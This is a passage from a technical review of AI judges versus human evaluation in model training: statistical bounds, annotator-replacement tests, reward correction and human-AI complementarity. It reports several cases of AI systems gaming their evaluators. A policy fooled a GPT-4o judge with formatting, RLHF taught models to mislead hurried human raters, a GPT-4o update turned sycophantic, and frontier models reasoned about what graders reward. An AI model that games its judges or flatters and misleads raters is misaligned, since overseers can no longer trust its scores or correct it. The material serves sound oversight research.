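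The proof first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method can beat the best-weighted one. It then limits the correlation, for a reason that an example can show. Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. The judge's verdicts are most informative if it catches all 100 bad answers and its 100 mistakes are all good answers that it fails. Even then, an answer it fails is as likely to be good as bad, and the gain is 1.8. If its mistakes are split evenly between good and bad answers, the gain is 1.25. The better the policy, the rarer its failures, and the harder they are to pick out when the judge makes a similar number of mistakes.

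A weak judge can also rank strong models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where the judge marks a model's answer correct if it matches the judge's own. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error. It therefore ranks the models in exactly the reverse of their true order.

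The judge in the running example agrees with people 75% of the time and the policy succeeds 52% of the time, so the bound does not yet apply, but the gain is still only 1.35. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the bound will apply once the true pass rate exceeds about 80%. Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models on a knowledge test and a chat benchmark. They found gains above two from pass-or-fail verdicts only when the best models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give its confidence as a probability helped somewhat.

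The bound of two does not apply to tasks where checking is much easier than doing. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the bound rises to eight. A judge that only has to compare a ferry notice with a log may be far more reliable than the policy that writes the notice, whereas a judge of medical advice needs medical knowledge.

### How many labels to collect

Estimating a pass rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 380 human labels, or about 285 with the help of the judge in the example. Comparing two versions of the policy takes many more. If the versions answer different prompts, a developer needs roughly 1,550 labels for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 52% to 57%. A developer can therefore use a few hundred labels to detect that a judge is far too generous, but usually not to detect whether the latest 100 training steps helped.

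Random samples are also a poor way to find a rare trick. If 0.1% of outputs contain it, a random sample of 300 will miss it 74% of the time. A developer looking for exploitable errors may do better to have people read only outputs that the judge scored highly, but the formulas above work on that sample only if they account for the selection.

### The alternative annotator test

The methods so far assume one human verdict per output. Another approach keeps each annotator's labels separate and tests whether the judge could replace one of the annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out each person in turn.

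1. With Anna left out, it compares the judge's label for each item with the labels of the remaining people, and does the same for Anna's own label.
2. It counts how often the judge matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and how often Anna matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. A t-test checks whether the judge's share is higher than Anna's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
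4. After repeating this for everyone and adjusting for the number of tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that out of 100 items, the judge agrees with the other annotators better than Anna does on 12, Anna does better on 18, and they tie on 70. The judge does at least as well as Anna on a share of 0.82, and Anna does at least as well as the judge on 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes the comparison with Anna (p = 0.006), but with 0.1 it does not (p = 0.23). A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the choice of allowance can decide whether it passes.

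Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On ratings of summaries, no model passed without examples in its prompt, but two passed when given four.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdsourced data rarely satisfy. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement in 2026. Their version repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within the all-human panel and within the mixed panel. By default, the judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the mixed panel has at most 10% more disagreement than the all-human panel. If the all-human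 panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement can be at most 0.44, which is an alpha of 0.56. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. About 100 items were often enough to run the test.

Both tests check whether one label from the judge is about as good as one label from a person. Training on AI feedback replaces all the people with the same judge, so its quirks recur across verdicts instead of partly cancelling out as different people's quirks do. Passing is a sensible minimum for a reward model, but the audits for exploitable errors are still necessary.

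### When several ratings are right

On some tasks people disagree because more than one rating is defensible. A reader may find a reply both "supportive" and "too familiar", for example. If the form allows only one choice, two raters who accept the same answers may appear to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) offers a framework for such tasks and finds that the way researchers ask for ratings can distort the comparison between judge and people. A developer can reduce the problem by letting raters mark every rating they would accept.

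Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where people agree clearly better than chance, with an alpha of at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for the judge to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass overall while misrepresenting a smaller group of annotators. When that group matters, as it might for a policy that will serve older patients, they suggest testing the judge on that group separately.

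### Using the human labels in training

A corrected pass rate measures the policy's performance but does not correct the reward used in training, because subtracting 8 points from every score leaves the advantages unchanged. Human labels can improve training only if they change which outputs score higher than others. Bai and colleagues combined human and AI comparisons, but neither corrected the other because people labelled helpfulness and the judge labelled harmlessness.

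Two results suggest how a correction could work. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that fitting a reward model to preference pairs is a logistic regression if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also works for logistic regression, where it corrects the judge's labels feature by feature instead of only on average.

For example, a reward model's only feature might be whether an answer is the longer of the two. The judge picks the longer answer in 70% of all pairs. In a random sample that people also labelled, the judge picks it in 71% of pairs and people pick it in 58%. The judge picks the longer answer 13 points too often, so the corrected share for all pairs is 57%. A reward model fitted to the judge's labels alone would give the longer answer a bonus of $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$. The correction reduces the bonus to $\ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28$, so training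 rewards the policy much less for padding its answers.

With many features, the corrections become noisier because they all rely on the same few hundred labels. The method's guarantee also does not cover a reward model whose whole network is trained, because the fitting problem then lacks the required mathematical form. The human labels cover only the answers the policy was writing when people read them, so a feature absent from those answers gets no correction, however strongly the judge favours it.

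## When human evaluation is needed

The corrections based on a small human sample treat human verdicts as the truth, but people make mistakes too, and on some outputs they are less accurate than the judge. A developer therefore needs to know which of a model's errors people can catch, and whether they can find them without checking every output.

### Which answers people get right

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) compared 416 crowdworkers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 3,957 questions with known answers. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. The table shows the results on the questions held out for testing.

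| Task | Questions | Three people | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this task? | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Which statements about a culture are true? | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Is this assistant's message deceptive? | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| Factual questions (the model could search the web) | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% |
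| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| Is this agent secretly sabotaging its task? | 106 | about 61% | 68.9% |
| Do law or medicine call for treating groups differently? | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% |

People and Sonnet had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

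People were best at spotting unsafe instructions for the robot. When the instructions were detailed and short, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, so they were partly more cautious overall. But they were more lenient than Sonnet on reports about insider trading. They cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet flagged as deceptive, and missed four deceptive ones that it caught.

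Some of the human advantage may come from the format of the test. When Sonnet marked several statements about a culture as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Since 93% of these questions have exactly one true statement, telling the model this might provide much of the benefit without human work.

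The study probably overstates how often people can correct a model on ordinary tasks, because Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), an earlier comparison, found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. On the other hand, the raters were crowdworkers, and specialists might correct the model more often.

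Even so, people supply information that a second model lacks. Human errors correlated with model errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. By Kohli's formula, a human panel and a model count as about 1.42 independent votes, and the two models as only 1.25. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

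### Finding the cases to send to people

Asking people about every output would cost too much, and in this comparison it would also have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. A *router* decides which outputs go to a person. Its gain over the model alone is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{sent, person right, model wrong}) - P(\text{sent, person wrong, model right})$$

A router that found all of the 12.7% and also sent 6% of the opposite kind would gain 6.7 points.

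Real routers performed far worse than this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pair. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better. The best rules for Sonnet added about one point over the whole test set. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had gained 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%.

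Most of these routers rely on the model's confidence, which is a poor guide to its mistakes. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. The router counted this consistency as certainty and kept the model's answer, which lost 39 human corrections. Using a language model to route questions by their content did not solve the problem either. On the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, the confidence router and two versions of the content router all missed the same useful corrections, about 59% of the total. On the other five datasets, all three missed the same 3% to 4%.

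If people review only the outputs that an AI judge is unsure about, they will miss the errors it makes confidently, which are the ones a policy can exploit most reliably. A random sample of all outputs includes these errors.

Fact-checking is an exception. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. The newer study had a similar result on factual questions, where adding human ratings raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on those questions, so switching to the better model would have helped more than adding people.

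### Asking people about part of an output

A person doesn't have to judge a whole output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which aspects of a document are worth a person's time when an AI has already scored all of them. In their simplest model, the overall verdict is a weighted sum of aspect scores, and the value of asking a person about aspect $j$ is

$$V_j = \beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

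Here $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human score that the AI scores cannot predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part affects the overall verdict. A made-up example for medical answers shows how the two factors combine:

| Aspect | Effect on verdict, $\beta$ | Unpredicted variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.44 |
| Completeness | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Formatting | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
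| Tone | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Suppose the judge always rates tone two points higher than doctors do. The gap is large, but a developer can predict the doctors' scores by subtracting two, so asking the doctors adds nothing. The judge's accuracy scores are harder to correct because they are nearly the same for every answer, while the doctors' scores vary widely.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using ten aspects such as novelty and rigour. Human scores on three well-chosen aspects, together with the AI scores, predicted a paper's average rating almost as well as human scores on all ten. The mean absolute errors differed by at most 0.013 points on a ten-point scale. Choosing the most important aspects, or those on which AI and people disagreed most, worked much worse.

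The test was retrospective. A language model extracted the "human" aspect scores from published reviews, so the errors would probably be larger with reviewers who scored the aspects directly. The rule also picked the same three aspects for every paper, so a developer can use it to decide which aspects to ask people about, but not which papers need human evaluation.

### How reliable human labels are

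Many of the human labels that developers treat as a standard are wrong or arbitrary. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human preferences in Anthropic's widely used chat dataset with the scores of eight reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human choice on 7.1% of the pairs, and only one to three did on another 18.7%.

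Disagreement with reward models doesn't prove that a label is wrong, so three new annotators examined 160 of the pairs. Where both the annotators' majority and all eight models opposed the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the original labels to plain mistakes. One label that all eight models opposed rated telling a dog owner to ask the dog what it wanted for Christmas as better than suggesting a bed and toys. In other pairs, both answers were harmful or irrelevant, or the annotators applied different standards. The sample is small, but it suggests that forcing a choice between two answers can create false precision.

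People can also become worse judges as the policy improves at persuading them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the policy was no better at the tasks, but people's false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. This is the same process as reward hacking with an AI judge, so hurried human ratings are not a safe reference for a policy trained to please people.

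Reward models still learned something from human labels that they did not learn from AI labels. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built CheemsBench, a benchmark of human preferences between Chinese chatbot answers. They also trained reward models from the same 72-billion-parameter model on different labels. A reward model's CheemsBench score is the average of its accuracy on pairs and the share of prompts on which it gets every pair right.

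| Training labels | Prompts | CheemsBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3,260 | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o | 27,861 | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a model trained on the human labels | 27,861 before filtering | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| Human and fully filtered GPT-4o | Both sets | 0.657 | 0.919 |

The human labels did better with about a ninth as many comparisons. CheemsBench favours them, because people labelled the benchmark using the same procedure, but they also did better on RewardBench, an English test with separate labels. In another experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues had 26 reward models each choose the best of 32 answers. Scores on CheemsBench predicted the quality of the chosen answers better than scores on a version labelled by GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o also graded two of the three tests.

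GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with newer judges. The third row is probably the most useful result for developers today. A few thousand human-labelled prompts made a much larger set of AI labels nearly as good as human ones.

### What testers and users noticed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

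Before OpenAI released the update, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It started to roll the update back three days after the release and has since said that launching it was the wrong call.

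Human judgment was on both sides of this decision. Users rated individual replies, and flattering replies can be pleasant. The testers spent much longer with the model and had a written description of how it should behave. The case therefore supports careful, open-ended evaluation more than human ratings in general. It is only one case, though, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

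A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported a less harmful case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed odd references to creatures asked for a check. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies had risen by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, that reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and the increase also spread to replies without that personality.

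People noticed the pattern, and an AI agent then helped find the cause by comparing training outputs with and without the words. A single goblin in a reply looked harmless, so an evaluator who rated replies one at a time could easily have missed the pattern. The post does not say whether an AI judge supplied the reward.

### A judge that had the right answer

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a training run in which GPT-4o compared a small model's answers with the known correct ones. Around step 400, the share of answers judged correct on SimpleQA, a factual test outside the training data, began to climb from about 5%, eventually reaching about 95%. This did not happen in any of the 15 other runs in the experiment.

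A simple program then looked for the correct answer in each response. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses. Only 6.7% of all responses contained the correct answer, and 85% of the accepted responses lacked it. Five repeat gradings gave almost the same result, so the judge's errors were consistent. Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, which contradicts the post's table. The post also doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below the 95% in the training curve.

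The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers similarly, the share judged correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Some of that increase could reflect real improvement if GPT-4o corrected answers while reformatting them.

Su then switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no further reward hacking. But the new judge both trains and evaluates the policies, so a trick that fools it could go unnoticed. In this case, a person had to notice a suspicious curve, but nobody had to grade thousands of answers, because a text search was a better check than a person's impression or the judge.

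### Correcting, labelling or writing the criteria

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) distinguishes three ways to involve people. They can correct an AI's verdicts, label outputs without seeing those verdicts, or write the criteria that the AI applies.

Correcting the AI's verdicts is quick, but people under time pressure tend to approve whatever it proposes, which Dietz calls the *rubber-stamp effect*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

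Shi and colleagues measured this by showing some raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right. On detailed unsafe plans for the robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. On the deception task, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time, so Sonnet's reasons probably persuaded raters to choose wrong answers.

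For each task, different people took part in each condition, and the study's records do not show whether Shi and colleagues assigned them at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the earlier studies found effects in the same direction. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that showing people two AI answers raised their accuracy on low-confidence items from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, and the AI alone scored 37.7%. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when shown its label, explanation and confidence, whereas showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

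The rubber-stamp effect can also bias an audit. If people see the judge's verdicts before they label the sample, they will repeat some of its errors. The judge's measured error rate will then be too low, and any correction based on it will be too small.

Labelling blind avoids this problem, so it is the right method for an audit sample, but it is hard work. Dietz points out that giving a single score to a long, complex answer is demanding, and that annotators change their standards as they go. Using several raters per item improves accuracy. On the questions about culture, individual raters were right 60.2% of the time on average, while the most common answer among three raters was right 71.0% of the time. Letting raters answer "both are bad" and give reasons, as Yeh and colleagues did, also makes it easier to tell a real preference from a forced one.

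People can use their knowledge of what matters to write criteria, and leave the repetitive matching to the judge. In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads anonymous outputs in random order and highlights important information or writes notes. A language model then turns each note into a precise question. The tool shows which outputs the question would match, and the expert can reword the question before the judge applies it to everything. Experts can also list things an answer should avoid, which could help with the one-sided rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Dietz reports no user study, so it is unclear how much better these criteria are than ones an AI would write. The criteria also cover only what experts thought of while reading the outputs available at the time.

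Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who research debate at Google DeepMind, favour a similar division of labour. They expect AI judges to supply the rewards in future training, while people design the debate rules, audit the results and improve the rules. Their experiments used mathematics problems whose answers they could look up for the audit. On tasks without known answers, people would still have to evaluate outputs for the audit, though far fewer than if they supplied the rewards themselves.

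### Conditions that call for people

Human evaluation is necessary when the goal is to satisfy people's own preferences, because there is nothing else to measure the judge against. A developer should ask the intended users, because other people may misjudge what they prefer. Shi and colleagues' raters picked the reply that the original user preferred only 46.1% of the time, no better than chance, although they did not have the earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the 2025 update, acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. The developer should ask users again after they have used the model for a while, since a reply can please someone at first and still be bad for them.

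When no stronger check is available, human evaluation helps only if people can recognise errors that the judge misses. A developer can test this with a pilot in which a few people label some outputs blind and a specialist settles their disagreements with the judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts, replacing the judge with these people improves accuracy only if they are right in more than half of the disagreements. In Shi and colleagues' full comparison, people were right in 45% of the cases where exactly one side was correct. On the short robot tasks, they were right in 49 of 66 such cases, or 74%. If people do no better than the judge, their labels can still reveal some of its errors but are not reliable enough to correct it.

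A policy that becomes more capable than its judge needs closer checking, but ordinary human ratings may not provide it. OpenAI (2026) reports that, without a special prompt, several frontier models reason explicitly during training about what the grader will reward. A policy that can do this for an AI judge could also learn what impresses a hurried human rater. People can contribute more by running tests, looking up sources or asking specialists than by reading an answer and scoring it.

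A better reason to involve people is that the rubric may be incomplete. This applies to almost every open-ended task, because no one can list every fault in advance. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that no existing evaluation covered, and Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's useless refusals by reading its outputs. For this to work, readers must set the rubric aside. Comparing a few dozen outputs from the start and end of training is quick and will reveal any habit that has become common. AI can do some of this work, since Mahmoud and colleagues used an AI panel to find that answers had become worse by standards outside the rubric, but such a panel can miss the same faults as the training judge.

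Serious consequences justify more checking but do not make people more accurate. They matter most when one kind of error is much worse than the other. On the short robot tasks, a rule that refuses whenever either people or Sonnet object would block 48 more unsafe tasks than Sonnet alone, and 15 more safe ones. The extra refusals are worthwhile if an unsafe action could injure someone and a refusal only causes delay. The rule needs no router, but people have to check every task, so it is more practical for a release decision or a few dangerous actions than for millions of training rewards. In medicine or law, the people would also need relevant expertise, as Lee and colleagues argued in recommending trained experts as the standard.

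### Where human rating adds little

When a program can check a result exactly, human ratings of it are slower and less reliable. People are still useful for checking how answers passed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, the programming policy passed by writing its own tests.

Human ratings are also impractical for very long outputs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt by an AI agent can reach millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and a training run may need thousands of ratings. The ratings may also be less accurate. On the sabotage task, which uses records of an agent's actions, individual raters were right only 56.0% of the time, and both models did better than three people together.

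People can still help evaluate such tasks if the developer gives them something smaller to check. A reader who cannot judge a million-token programming session can often tell whether the final program does what the customer asked, or whether one suspicious command had a legitimate purpose. But if the AI judge selects the commands, people will see only the ones it flags as suspicious, so some of the excerpts should come from random points in the session.
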